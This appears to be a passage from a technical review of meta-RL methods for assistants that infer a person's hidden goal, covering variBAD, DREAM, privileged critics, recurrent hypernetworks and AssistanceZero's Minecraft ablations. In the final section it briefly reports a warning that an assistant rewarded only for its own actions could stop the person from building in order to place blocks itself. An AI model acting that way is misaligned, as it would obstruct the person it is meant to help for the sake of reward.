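The program can compute labels other than the task itself, and the log-loss argument applies to any label that depends on the task and the history. Humplik and colleagues tried the training task's index, an embedding (a list of numbers summarizing the task) from a previously trained policy, and the action an expert on that task would take. All of these helped on Numpad, but a description of the task worked best. Expert actions and embeddings led to more overfitting, and even with the best label, the agents did worse on held-out sequences than on training sequences.

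Expert actions can be a poor label for an assistant because they can omit distinctions it needs, although they have the appeal of covering only what matters for the next decision. In the tea example, a helper who knows the drink fetches the teapot with probability 0.7 under both of two beliefs that the assistant needs to tell apart, so a perfect predictor of expert actions would give the same output for both. On the slot machine, predicting the best arm also worked worse than predicting every arm's payout rate, though still better than using no labels. This is probably for a similar reason, since a good player has to know which arms it is still unsure about.

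### The auxiliary loss in a later comparison

Kamienny, Pirotta and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Adaptive Exploration Strategies in Dynamic Environments Through Informed Policy Regularization*, report scores for the auxiliary-loss design. They call it "task inference" and credit it to Humplik and colleagues, but they test only the version in which policy and prediction share a memory, so their results don't show how a separate belief network would perform.

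They also introduce their own method, IMPORT, which uses the task label as an input. It trains two policies that share their final layers. The informed policy receives an embedding of the true task, while the recurrent policy receives its memory instead. Only the recurrent policy is deployed. An optional extra loss trains the memory to be close to the embedding. The embedding is shaped by reward, so it can leave out details of the task that don't affect what to do.

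| Test (higher is better) | Reward only | Auxiliary loss | IMPORT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot machine, 5 arms | 73.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| Slot machine, 10 arms | 54.2 | 58.8 | 61.4 |
| Slot machine, 20 arms | 30.5 | 32.2 | 42.3 |
| CartPole (balancing a pole), fixed physics | 81.3 | 90.4 | 96.4 |
| Acrobot (swinging up a two-part arm), changing physics | −459.0 | −223.6 | −101.7 |

These results are averages over three runs, and in the slot-machine rows the payout rates could change during an episode. The auxiliary loss beat reward alone in 14 of the 15 comparisons that Kamienny and colleagues report. The improvement was large on Acrobot, but several of the slot-machine differences are too small to mean much. With 20 arms, the auxiliary loss gained less than two points, while IMPORT gained almost twelve. Kamienny and colleagues argue that the auxiliary loss wastes training on irrelevant parts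 of the label. In this task the label lists all 20 payout rates, although the policy only needs to find one good arm.

### The circularity problem

Labels can teach an agent to interpret evidence, but some evidence appears only if the agent looks for it. *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) points out that training on reward is circular in such cases. A policy can't learn to use information it doesn't yet gather, and reward doesn't reinforce gathering information until the policy can use it.

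In the tea example with beliefs of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, suppose that asking "milk or lemon?" reduces the reward by 0.1. An assistant that asks and interprets the answer correctly gets an average reward of 0.8. One that always fetches the teapot gets 0.7 without asking and 0.6 if it asks and ignores the answer. One that fetches a random pot in response to the answer gets 0.4. At the start of training, the assistant can't interpret the answers, so PPO trains it to ask less often. It then receives fewer answers to learn from, and its average reward can stay at 0.7 permanently.

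Liu and colleagues studied this in a tiny problem where one of several exploratory actions reveals which later action pays off. An agent that tries a random action 10% of the time, with eight actions to choose from, would take the revealing one by chance about once in 80 episodes. Each time, it would probably waste what it had learned, which lowers its estimate of that action's value. Their own algorithm, DREAM, breaks the circle by training the two halves separately:

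- A task policy receives a compressed code for the true problem, so it can learn to use information before anything has gathered it. A penalty on the size of the code removes whatever the policy doesn't need.
- An exploring policy earns a reward at each step for how much the new observation improves a decoder's prediction of that code. It doesn't have to wait for the task policy to become competent.
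- At test time, the decoder's prediction from the exploration replaces the true code.

They prove that the two objectives together still lead to the highest possible return if the networks are expressive enough and exploration is long enough to reveal everything relevant. In their simplified setting, they also prove that RL² needs more samples than DREAM by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of exploration.

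The experiments were designed to require exploration. In one, an agent could touch a map to learn where a set of buses went. In another, it had to look inside fridges before cooking, and in a third it had to walk around a barrier to read a sign. DREAM found near-optimal strategies in all of them. E-RL², a variant of RL², received 3.8 times less reward than DREAM on the cooking task and never learned to read the sign. IMPORT did even worse on the cooking task and also never learned to read the sign. It had the same labels as DREAM, so having labels is not enough for an agent to learn to explore well.

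Liu and colleagues say that Humplik and colleagues' method still has a circular dependency, but they don't test this. The criticism seems half right. A belief network can learn from old episodes that "milk" points to coffee, even while the policy is still ignoring the answer. With a good belief as input, the policy has much less to learn. But it still has to discover from returns that asking is worthwhile, and if it stops asking before the belief network has enough answers to learn from, the circular dependency returns. Humplik and colleagues' agents did learn Bayes-optimal search on the semicircle, but in that task looking for the target and going to it are the same behaviour. Liu and colleagues object to benchmarks of this kind because an agent can explore them just by trying different solutions.

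How much of this carries over depends on what the assistant has to do to learn the user's goal. A Minecraft player keeps building while the assistant stands still, so the assistant receives evidence without acting. The remaining difficulty is memory. Storing evidence doesn't help the network until its later layers use it, and those layers can't learn to use evidence that isn't stored. Training on goal labels, as AssistanceZero does with its goal-prediction loss, addresses this directly. DREAM's solution fits less well for assistants that must ask questions, because it relies on a separate exploration phase in which task rewards don't count, while every question takes up a real person's time.

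### Teachers that see too much

Since then, much of the work has been on the broader question of how to use privileged information, which is available in training but not at deployment. The obvious method is to train an expert that sees the hidden state and have the deployed policy imitate it. The expert's problem is much easier, and this approach has had a lot of success in robotics.

Imitation causes problems because the expert never has to deal with uncertainty. In a grid world from *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026), the teacher sees all eight surrounding cells, while the student sees only the three in front of it. The teacher's fastest route involves no turning, but a student that never turns walks into obstacles it can't see. According to *RAIL* (2026), imitation loses nothing if the teacher's extra information doesn't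 affect its action once the student's observation is known. A helper who knows the goal almost inevitably violates this condition because its actions depend on the goal, and an assistant that imitates such a helper ends up doing Thompson sampling.

In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) studied when imitation is still good enough. In their theoretical model, each observation identifies the hidden state except with a small probability $\delta$. If the state evolves deterministically, evidence accumulates, and an ideal imitator's loss is at most proportional to $\delta$, however long the episode. If the state keeps changing at random, old evidence becomes less informative, and in the worst case the imitator's behaviour drifts further from the expert's with every step.

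Song and colleagues' experiments with simulated walking robots fit this pattern. Without random disturbances, a method in which the expert corrects the student's own attempts did at least as well as reinforcement learning on all three robots and took less time. As they added noise to the motors, reinforcement learning generally did better. The best expert to imitate was sometimes one trained with more noise than the student would face, probably because such an expert reacts less sharply to small differences that the student can't see.

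A person's goal usually stays fixed during an episode, which puts assistants closer to the favourable case. But a single human action gives much less information about the goal than the observations in this model give about the state. In the two-goal example, an assistant that guesses the more likely goal is wrong half the time at first and a quarter of the time after one step. Many of the important decisions fall in this early period. Imitation also can't teach actions whose only purpose is to gather information, as Song and colleagues acknowledge.

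*Active Feature Acquisition by Distilling an Oracle Teacher* (2026) offers a way around that last limit. It covers systems that choose which measurement to take before making a prediction. The teacher is given the right answer and the values of the measurements not yet taken, and it picks the next measurement for the student. Imitation worked here, presumably because the teacher's actions gather information. The student still can't match the teacher every time, because it can at best pick the teacher's most common choice given what it has seen. An equivalent teacher for an assistant would be given the goal and would demonstrate which question to ask.

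### Giving the goal to the critic

Designers can also give the hidden information only to the critic, which they discard after training. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (Ebi, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) proves that this leaves the policy gradient unbiased as long as the critic also receives the history. For a fixed history and action, averaging the informed critic's values over the posterior gives the value that an ordinary critic should predict. The policy therefore has the same optimum, and any benefit comes from less noisy training.

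Suppose the assistant in the two-goal example has a belief of 0.88 in A and currently helps half the time. An ordinary critic predicts a return of about 0.25. Helping then returns 0.75 more than predicted if the goal is A and 3.25 less if it is B. A critic that knows the goal predicts 0.5 for A and −1.5 for B, so the differences shrink to +0.5 and −1.5. Both critics put the average advantage of helping at about 0.25, but the informed critic's estimate is much less noisy. This removes much of the effect of unlucky samples, which make it hard for PPO to learn when to help.

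A critic that receives the goal and the current state but not the history does not have this guarantee. The assistant's next action depends on what it remembers, so the same state and goal can lead to different returns. Ebi and colleagues also report that a well-chosen part of the hidden state can work as well as, or better than, all of it.

An assistant trained this way remains an end-to-end recurrent policy. It never predicts the goal or receives a belief, although its training uses the goal in every episode. This makes it a useful control for any experiment on goal beliefs, because some of a belief network's gain over a reward-only policy may come from access to the goal during training.

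According to *Reinformed Dreamer* (2026), theory now explains why privileged critics help, but there is still no detailed account for representations trained on privileged information. The log-loss derivation explains what a belief network learns, but not how much it speeds up learning for the policy that uses its output. After later experiments, the case for task labels also looks weaker than it did in 2019. *Recurrent Hypernetworks are Surprisingly Strong in Meta-RL* (Beck, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) found that a recurrent policy with a different architecture, trained on reward alone, matched or beat agents with task labels and blocked gradients.

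## Variational belief learning and the tuned recurrent baselines

Humplik and colleagues trained their belief network on task labels, and the choice of label affected how well it worked. Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019) showed in *VariBAD* that an agent can learn a belief without labels by predicting the states and rewards of its own episodes. VariBAD, short for variational Bayes-adaptive deep RL, approximately solves a Bayes-adaptive decision process. It did better than the recurrent policies of its time. This result seemed to favour explicit beliefs until other researchers built better recurrent policies.

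### How variBAD learns a belief

VariBAD represents the hidden task by a short list of numbers $m$, called a latent variable because the agent never observes it. All tasks share one learned reward function and one learned transition function, and both take $m$ as an extra input. Nobody specifies what the numbers in $m$ mean, so training is free to find any code that helps predict what happens in each task. Three networks use this code:

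- The encoder is a recurrent network that reads the states, actions and rewards so far. It outputs a mean and a variance for each number in $m$, and these define a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, which serves as the agent's belief.
- The decoder receives a random sample of $m$ from that distribution. Given a state and an action from the episode, it predicts the next state and the reward.
- The policy receives the current state together with the means and variances. A standard algorithm such as PPO trains it on reward.

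As in the label-trained belief networks, the reward signal trains the policy but not the encoder. Zintgraf and colleagues found that training the encoder on reward too was usually unnecessary and that skipping it saved time. On one task they estimate that variBAD trained in about 48 hours and RL² in about 60, because PPO could reuse the outputs of variBAD's encoder instead of recomputing them. *Context Representation via Action-Free Transformer encoder-decoder for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives another reason for the separation: reward gradients could tie the belief to whatever helps the current policy, at the expense of the general structure of the tasks.

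At deployment, the encoder and policy run without the decoder. The policy therefore receives a belief as input, even though the true goal was never a training target. This combination was not among the four designs at the start, and it falls between the learned goal predictor and the end-to-end policy. Removing the decoder and its loss and letting reward train the encoder would leave essentially RL². Comparing variBAD with RL² therefore mostly tests whether training the memory to make predictions helps.

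### The evidence lower bound

The encoder and decoder should together give a high probability to the trajectories that actually occur. Let $\tau$ be all the states and rewards of a training run and $\tau_{:t}$ the agent's experience up to time $t$. The probability of $\tau$ is an average over every possible value of $m$, which is too expensive to compute. VariBAD instead maximizes a quantity that can never exceed the logarithm of that probability:

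$$\log p(\tau) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q(m \mid \tau_{:t})}\big[\log p(\tau \mid m)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(m \mid \tau_{:t})\,\|\,p(m)\big).$$

Here $q$ is the encoder's Gaussian, $p(\tau \mid m)$ comes from the decoder and $p(m)$ is a prior over codes. The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound (ELBO). The inequality follows from rewriting the average over $m$ as an average under $q$ and then using the fact that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms.

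The first term, the reconstruction term, sums the log-probabilities that the decoder gave to each state and reward, so it rises when $m$ contains information that helps prediction. The KL term penalizes the encoder for moving its belief away from the prior. Together they make the encoder store a detail only if it improves the reconstruction term by more than it increases the KL penalty.

The prior is a standard Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 at the start of a task, and the encoder's previous output $q(m \mid \tau_{:t-1})$ after that. If the agent learns something that moves one number in $m$ from mean 0 and standard deviation 1 to mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, the KL penalty is about 0.82. With a fixed prior, the same penalty would apply at every later step where the encoder kept that belief. When the previous belief is the prior, the penalty applies only once, and it is zero at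 any step that leaves the belief unchanged. Zintgraf, Schulze and colleagues (2021) compare this to a Bayesian filtering update in the longer journal version of *VariBAD*, and report that it works better in practice. The objective is then no longer strictly a lower bound on $\log p(\tau)$, because the previous belief already reflects the past that the decoder has to reconstruct again.

The decoder also has to predict the trajectory after time $t$, which is available for training once the episode is over. To make this possible, the encoder has to represent which unvisited cells might contain the goal. If it were trained only to reconstruct the past, it could simply store a record of it, such as a list of the cells where the agent found no reward.

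The Gaussian does not have to resemble the posterior it represents. In the two-goal example, if A and B had separate codes, a belief of 0.73 in A would need a distribution with two peaks, and a Gaussian has only one. The networks can instead use intermediate values of $m$ to mean "probably A", which the decoder converts into probabilities. The variance can therefore be small even when the agent is unsure of the goal. To find out what the agent believes, one has to look at the decoder's predictions from $m$, as Zintgraf and colleagues did in their first experiment.

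### Searching a grid and running in a direction

In that experiment, the agent starts in the bottom-left corner of a 5-by-5 grid and looks for a goal it can't see. It gains 1 point for each step on the goal and loses 0.1 for each step elsewhere. After 15 steps, the agent returns to the corner with its memory intact. It aims to maximize its total score over four such episodes.

The Bayes-optimal agent sweeps through the cells that might contain the goal, and from the second episode it does as well as an agent that knew the goal from the start. Zintgraf and colleagues compared this with posterior sampling, a popular shortcut based on Thompson sampling. The agent draws one possible goal from its posterior, acts as if that goal were certain, then updates the posterior and draws again. If it walks to one cell and finds nothing, it may revisit cells on its way to the next guess. Posterior sampling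 needed six episodes to match an agent that knew the goal, while variBAD needed three.

The decoder's predictions also behaved like a belief. They ruled out each cell the agent had visited, and the variance of $m$ fell almost to zero once the agent found the goal. In the journal version, Zintgraf and colleagues add that the predicted probabilities were generally a little too high.

RL² did nearly as well in the same grid. VariBAD found the exact Bayes-optimal strategy in 4 of 20 training runs and RL² in none, but in the other runs both agents came very close. Their search was usually slightly inefficient, leaving cells for the second episode that were not all on one short path. The agents differed more clearly when Zintgraf and colleagues ran them beyond the four episodes they had trained for. RL²'s performance dropped after the fourth episode, probably because its 128-number memory drifted,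 while variBAD's belief remained stable. In this task, an agent could learn to search without learning to predict, but learning to predict made its memory more stable.

The harder tests used robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. A cheetah or a four-legged "ant" had to run either forwards or backwards without being told which, a cheetah had to run at an unknown speed, and a walker had to cope with unknown body and friction parameters. Of the five methods, only variBAD and RL² adapted within a single episode of 200 steps. PEARL, which resembles posterior sampling, did well only from the third episode. In the cheetah direction task, it could run the wrong way for the first two episodes because it had selected a direction and kept using it.

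RL² did worse than variBAD on the cheetah direction task and learned more slowly and less stably. That task has only two possible goals, so a single number can represent the belief. RL²'s memory surely had room for that number, so training is the more likely cause of the worse results. On the speed task, RL²'s performance sometimes fell when the cheetah was reset to the start. Zintgraf and colleagues suggest that a cheetah already running at the right speed can infer the task from its velocity, so RL² may have stopped storing the task in memory. The theory of what memory can leave out allows this until a reset removes the velocity.

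Zintgraf and colleagues trained the decoder to predict only rewards in all the MuJoCo tasks. This worked better than also predicting the next state, even for the walker, whose physics changed from task to task.

Zhang, Qian and Liu (2024), in *Memory Sequence Length of Data Sampling Impacts the Adaptation of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, compared PEARL with a version of variBAD that learns from stored episodes. The two reached similar average returns on a cheetah speed task and on a task where an ant walks to a hidden point on a semicircle. VariBAD did much better when a simpler robot received a reward only on reaching its target. PEARL was also more sensitive to whether it trained on old or recent data. Zhang and colleagues attribute variBAD's advantage to its Bayes-optimal objective. But PEARL trains its encoder by predicting returns, while variBAD does so by predicting the environment,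 so the experiment can't separate the effect of the objective from the effect of encoder training.

Another drawback of posterior sampling is that it gives an assistant no reason to ask questions, because it treats each guess as certain.

### Better recurrent policies

Researchers had often put little effort into designing the recurrent policies that lost these comparisons. Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2022), in *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs*, designed one carefully and tested it in 21 environments that earlier papers had used for six specialised methods, keeping the same settings for every environment within a benchmark. Their agent did at least as well as the specialised methods in 18 of the 21 environments, and far better in some.

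The design choices with the largest effects were these:

- **Separate memories for actor and critic.** When the two shared one recurrent network, the agent failed to learn either of two simple tasks. The critic's gradients were on a different scale from the actor's and probably drowned them out.
- **The learning algorithm.** Ni and colleagues used TD3 and SAC, two algorithms that learn from stored episodes, where most earlier baselines had used PPO or a relative that needs fresh ones.
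- **The length of the training sequences.** A window of 64 steps was a good starting point, but the best length depended on the task.
- **The inputs.** Giving the network previous rewards sometimes helped it work out what was hidden.

The choice between an LSTM and the GRU, a simpler recurrent layer, usually made little difference. Ni and colleagues also report how much a single change could improve the best overall version of their agent, choosing the environments where the effect was largest:

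| Single change | Environment | Return before | Return after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add previous rewards to the inputs | Walker, velocities hidden | 981.6 | 1345.0 |
| Replace TD3 with SAC | Ant, velocities hidden | 310.7 | 2123.5 |
| Lengthen the window from 64 to 400 steps | Cheetah, unknown target speed | −85.2 | −74.6 |
| Shorten the window from 64 to 5 steps | Walker, positions hidden | 121.4 | 264.3 |

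Some of these effects are larger than the gains that researchers have credited to explicit beliefs. Ni and colleagues also trained "oracle" policies that could see the hidden part of the state, but these often did worse than the recurrent agent, which couldn't see it. More information can't make the best possible policy worse, and Ni and colleagues blame the settings, which they had tuned only for the recurrent agent. If poor settings can cancel out the advantage of knowing the hidden state, they can also cancel out the advantage of a good belief about it.

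The total of 18 out of 21 is still weaker evidence about hidden goals than it might seem, because only six of the environments are meta-RL tasks. Eight hide part of the robot's position or velocity, and the rest test such things as robustness to changed physics and delayed rewards. The results against variBAD were mixed. On the semicircle and in a task with wind, Ni and colleagues' agent beat the version of variBAD that learns from stored episodes. It beat the original version on the cheetah direction task but lost to it when an ant or a simulated humanoid had to run in an unknown direction.

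Ni and colleagues point out that algorithms using stored episodes also do worse than PPO on these two tasks when nothing is hidden, so the losses may have little to do with beliefs. The win on the cheetah is also weaker evidence about beliefs, because the two agents again used different learning algorithms. Ni and colleagues suggest that the end-to-end policy won against the stored-episode version of variBAD because variBAD's policy trains on task representations computed earlier, which can go out of date, whereas an end-to-end policy has no separate representation to update.

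### Recurrent hypernetworks

In their 2023 work on recurrent hypernetworks, Beck and colleagues found Ni and colleagues' evidence on meta-RL inconclusive. Ni and colleagues had compared the recurrent agent with only one specialised meta-RL method, and had given the recurrent agent extra tuning. Beck and colleagues then ran a broader comparison with the same number of tuning runs for every method, and a recurrent policy trained on reward alone performed best in most of it.

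In Beck and colleagues' agent, a hypernetwork (a network that outputs the weights of another network) turns the memory into the weights of a small policy, which then takes the current state as input. Histories that suggest different tasks can therefore produce different policies. An ordinary recurrent policy instead feeds its memory into the layers that choose the action. Beck and colleagues initialize the hypernetwork so that every history produces the same weights, and it learns to vary them during training. The agent did much worse with a more standard initialization.

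Beck and colleagues compared the recurrent hypernetwork with methods including a version of variBAD with its own hypernetwork and several agents trained on task labels. They designed one grid task to be hard for end-to-end learning. The goal is visible only in the first step of each episode, so training on task labels directly teaches an agent to remember it, while the recurrent agent has to discover from reward that remembering is useful. The recurrent hypernetwork still learned fastest, and it had the highest final return on this grid and two others.

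The recurrent hypernetwork won by a wide margin on the MuJoCo direction tasks and by a small one on the cheetah speed task. The exception was the walker, where 65 parameters define the task and two label-trained agents were each slightly better in one respect. In a memory test set in Minecraft (unrelated to the house-building game), the agent sees a red or green signal, passes through 16 rooms and then must turn the way the signal indicated. It gains 4 points for a correct turn and loses 3 for a wrong one. The variBAD agent learned to get through the rooms but did not reliably remember the signal. The recurrent hypernetwork learned to turn correctly within two attempts.

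These results count against the view that reward is too weak a signal to teach a network what to remember. But the plain recurrent policy was still a weak baseline, partly because it received the current state only through its memory. Feeding the state directly to the action layers helped a good deal, especially on the grids, and the hypernetwork helped further. Beck and colleagues think that relying on memory for the current state makes a policy too sensitive to small changes in that memory, which makes training unstable. Their analysis is preliminary, and most of their results average only three training runs.

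They also tried the auxiliary-loss design, adding a task-prediction loss to the recurrent policies. On the grid, this lowered the return of every version they tested, at a weight of either 10% or 50%. Kamienny and colleagues had found that such a loss usually helped an ordinary recurrent policy. Both findings could be true if the loss helps a network that has trouble using its memory but hinders one that has already learned to use it.

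### Comparisons since 2025

Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) ran the cleanest test of the decoder in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*. They trained RL² and a variBAD-like agent with the same layers and layer sizes, except that the variBAD-like agent also had decoders for the next observation and reward. Only the prediction loss trained that agent's encoder. The tasks were small enough to compute the Bayes-optimal solution for comparison.

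Both agents came close to the optimal return on ordinary slot machines, on slot machines whose payout rates changed, and in a task where a cart had to find which end of a track was the goal. Their results differed when information was harder to get. In the Tiger problem, the agent gains 10 points for opening the door that hides a treasure, loses 100 for opening the door that hides a tiger, and loses 1 if it listens for the tiger. When the tiger moved between the doors and listening was unreliable, only the agent with decoders approached the optimal return.

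A second task resembles the situation of an assistant that can ask a question. One of ten arms gives a reward of 5 and the others give 1, while an eleventh "oracle" arm gives between 0.1 and 1, and the exact amount reveals which arm gives 5. Pulling the oracle arm first earns about 0.85 less on average than a random guess among the ten, but the agent can then earn 5 on every later pull. The agent with decoders learned this strategy. RL² learned to pull the oracle arm but did not consistently use the information it revealed.

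The agent with decoders also did better when the task changed. Kuo and colleagues trained both agents on a moving-tiger task in which listening was 70% accurate, then tested them at 80%. The average return was about −16 for the agent with decoders and −26 for RL². The internal states of the agent with decoders were also closer to the exact Bayesian beliefs, even in tasks where RL² earned just as much. Removing the KL term made this match worse in most tasks, and also training the encoder on reward did not improve it.

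The RL² agent in this study, however, used one recurrent network for both its action and value outputs. That arrangement failed for Ni and colleagues, though they tested it with different learning algorithms. The agent with decoders also shared a network, but its reward gradients never reached the shared part, so some of its advantage may come from avoiding a known problem with shared memories. A recurrent agent with separate memories, or with a hypernetwork, would be a fairer comparison on the oracle task.

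*VariBASed* (2026) combines variational beliefs with planning and tests the resulting agent on function optimization and grid exploration. Its recurrent PPO baseline did not learn effectively, but this is weak evidence against recurrent policies, since RL² nearly solved Zintgraf and colleagues' grid. The planning agent also had problems, as its learning curves soon levelled off and then declined slightly.

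Transformers have been used on both sides of the debate. *Context Representation via Action-Free Transformer encoder-decoder for Meta Reinforcement Learning* uses one to infer the task. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, trace the end-to-end approach from RL² to DeepMind's large, general-purpose Adaptive Agent. They observe that large models increasingly show behaviours that researchers once had to engineer through special training, but that without precise measures it is hard to tell whether this is genuine meta-learning. A transformer policy can look back at earlier steps directly, so it should have less trouble remembering a signal from 16 rooms ago, but it still has to learn which of a person's actions are evidence of their goal.

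### What an assistant's decoder should predict

VariBAD's encoder reads the rewards so far, which a deployed assistant doesn't have, so an assistant's decoder has to explain the human's actions instead. Its version of the objective could be

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(m \mid h_t)}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{T} \log p(a^H_i \mid s_i, m)\Big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(m \mid h_t)\,\|\,q(m \mid h_{t-1})\big),$$

where the sum covers the human's actions before and after time $t$. The state transitions drop out, as they did in Bayes' rule. The decoder $p(a^H \mid s, m)$ is then a learned human model with the code $m$ in place of the goal, much like the variational models of other agents that some researchers train for games with hidden partners.

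In this version, the encoder and decoder could learn from recordings of real people whose goals are unknown, whereas a predictor trained on goal labels needs episodes with known goals. The policy would still need a simulation with rewards, and the simulated people would have to behave enough like the recorded ones for the learned belief to mean the same thing in both settings.

The decoder could also predict rewards, because the simulation computes them and only the encoder, which must work without them, is kept for deployment. Predicting rewards is useful when a small difference in behaviour goes with a large difference in what the person wants. For example, two users might act identically except that one hesitates briefly over the milk because of an allergy. Recording the hesitation hardly improves the prediction of future actions, so the KL term may lead the encoder to drop it. If the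 encoding must also predict the penalty for serving milk, the encoder is much more likely to keep it. Training an end-to-end policy on reward already encourages it to retain such details, but variBAD loses this effect by blocking the reward gradients.

### When the belief carries no information

Variational training can also fail completely, with the decoder ignoring $m$ and the encoder always outputting the prior. The policy then receives the same "belief" whatever the person does. This failure is fairly likely with human actions, because a single action often gives little information about the goal. In the two-goal example, a decoder that ignores the goal has an average log loss of 0.69 on the first step, and one that is given the goal has a loss of 0.56. Early in training, when $m$ is mostly noise, the decoder may do better by ignoring it than by using it. The KL term then removes whatever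 information the encoder had started to store.

The state can also make $m$ redundant. The decoder receives the state at each future step, and late in a building task that state is a half-finished house, which makes the next block easy to guess. The decoder can therefore predict the late actions well without $m$, although the assistant needed to know the goal much earlier. Designers could reduce this problem by having the decoder predict later actions from the current state instead of future states, so that only $m$ provides information about what the person will build.

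The code $m$ may carry a lot of information but still miss what the assistant needs to know. If people differ more in how they move than in what they want, an action decoder will make $m$ encode their movement habits. Goal labels avoid this because they specify which differences between people matter.

Sparse rewards cause a related failure in the original variBAD. *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Zintgraf, Feng and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent looking for treasure in tall grass. It could search the grass, or it could climb a mountain, see the treasure and walk straight to it. If the agent rarely finds treasure in training, almost every reward is zero, and a decoder that always predicts zero is almost always right. The encoder then learns nothing about where the treasure might be, so the policy has no useful belief and can't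 learn to search for it.

Their method, HyperX, adds two bonuses to the reward during training. One rewards the agent for reaching new combinations of state and belief, so it tries different ways of gathering information. The other rewards it for visiting places where the decoder still predicts badly, because the encoder needs more data there. Both bonuses shrink as training goes on, so that the final policy pursues only the real reward. HyperX learned tasks with sparse rewards on which the earlier methods failed or learned only poor strategies.

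Sparse reward is less of a problem for learning an assistant's belief, because the simulated person keeps acting whether or not the assistant is rewarded. An action decoder can learn from those actions even if the only reward comes when the house is finished. The bonuses could still help with questions, which PPO tends to train an assistant to stop asking before it can interpret the answers. A bonus for poorly predicted observations would keep it asking during that period, and the extra questions wouldn't bother a simulated person.

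The decoder could also be useful after deployment. Zintgraf and colleagues warn that on tasks unlike those in training, the encoder may update its belief wrongly and the policy may not respond well to the result. They suggest keeping the decoder to check how wrong its predictions are. In variBAD this check uses observed rewards or states, but an assistant could compare the person's next action with the predicted one. A long run of badly predicted actions would suggest that the person behaves unlike anyone in the training data, and that the assistant should rely less on its belief about what they want.

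## The Minecraft building ablations

The assistants that Laidlaw and colleagues trained in Minecraft couldn't observe their rewards, unlike most of the meta-RL agents in these comparisons. An end-to-end recurrent assistant trained with PPO contributed nothing, while AssistanceZero built about a quarter of each house. But the two methods differ in many ways besides the explicit goal prediction, and the ablations (runs that remove or change one component) isolate the effects of only some of these differences.

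### The game and the scores

The game uses a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 cells, each holding one of ten block types, including air. The goal is a house of at most 9 by 8 by 8 cells from a dataset of houses that people had built freely. Laidlaw and colleagues reserved some of these houses for testing. Both players receive +1 for an action that brings the grid one step closer to the goal house and −1 for an action that takes it one step further away.

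The human model in these experiments is a recurrent network trained to imitate people. It learned from 18 recorded episodes in which five people built houses, half the time alone and half the time with an experienced helper. In 20 minutes the model finishes about 71% of a house, compared with 95% for the people, which leaves an assistant plenty to do. Because the model has a memory, its next action can depend on more than the current state and the goal. Strictly speaking, a sufficient belief would have to cover that memory too.

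Each assistant then played 1,000 test episodes with the same human model:

| Assistant | House completed (%) | Human's place and break actions | Built by the assistant (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (human model alone) | 70.8 | 200 | – |
| Recurrent PPO | 71.6 | 203 | 0.0 |
| PPO without the LSTM | 72.4 | 200 | 2.2 |
| The same, rewarded only for its own actions | 74.0 | 200 | 3.5 |
| The same, with an auxiliary loss | 74.1 | 191 | 7.2 |
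| AssistanceZero | 79.8 | 158 | 27.0 |
| AssistanceZero without search at test time | 80.2 | 158 | 27.3 |

The best PPO assistant saved the human model 9 actions, while AssistanceZero saved it 42 and got more of the house built. The margins of error in the last column are at most 1.5 points, so test noise can't explain the gap. But these margins seem to reflect variation between test episodes, so they are little help in estimating how much retraining the same assistant would change the results.

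### Why PPO learned to do nothing

Laidlaw and colleagues think that the reward signal was too noisy for PPO to learn from. Some arithmetic shows how this could happen.

If the assistant places a block that is correct with probability $p$, its expected reward is

$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times (-1) = 2p - 1,$$

so placing the block is only worthwhile if $p$ is above one half. An untrained policy is nowhere near that. Suppose half of the empty cells within reach belong to the house, and the policy picks one of the nine solid block types at random. Then $p$ is about 0.06 and the average block costs 0.89 points. Waiting costs nothing. PPO therefore makes placing blocks less likely before the assistant has learned where they go. Learning a little about the house doesn't fix this, because an assistant that has improved from 0.06 to 0.4 still loses 0.2 points per block.

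Good actions are also hard to recognise from their results. A block with $p = 0.6$ earns 0.2 on average, but each placement earns either +1 or −1, so it takes about 100 placements before the average is two standard errors above zero. The shared reward makes this worse because it includes points from the human's actions. The human model places or breaks about 200 blocks in an episode of up to 1,500 steps. If those actions are spread evenly over a full-length episode, then with the discount factor of 0.95 that Laidlaw and colleagues used, they add more variance to the return than the assistant's own block does. This raises the number of placements needed to roughly 230, and the assistant has to learn this separately for situations that its network doesn't already treat as similar.

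The PPO assistants' behaviour mostly fits this account. When trained on the shared reward, they either moved around and waited or kept placing and breaking the same block. The second behaviour makes sense if placing a wrong block loses 1 point and removing it regains that point. To reduce the noise, Laidlaw and colleagues also trained PPO assistants only on the reward from their own actions. They warn that this no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous, because an assistant could earn more reward by stopping the person from building so that it can place the blocks itself.

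A PPO agent that built alone from a visible plan completed nearly the whole house. This supports the idea that the hidden goal caused the PPO assistant's difficulty, but it isn't a clean control, because the solo agent had no partner adding noise to its reward and trained for longer. According to the listed settings, it trained for 32 million steps, while the assistant trained for about 4.9 million.

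One run fits the account less well. When Laidlaw and colleagues removed the entropy bonus (an extra reward for keeping actions varied) from a PPO assistant with two auxiliary losses, its score was −14.4%. The assistant and the human model together finished only 62.4% of the house, less than the human model managed alone. So PPO could also fail by building the wrong things.

### The auxiliary loss was not goal prediction

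The auxiliary loss in the best PPO run rewards correct block placement. Whenever the assistant places a block in a cell that the house fills, the loss compares the block's type with the correct type for that cell. The weight of the loss falls from 1 to 0 over the first two million steps. Because this is not a goal-prediction loss, the usual choice in this literature, the 7.2% should not be read as a small success for goal prediction.

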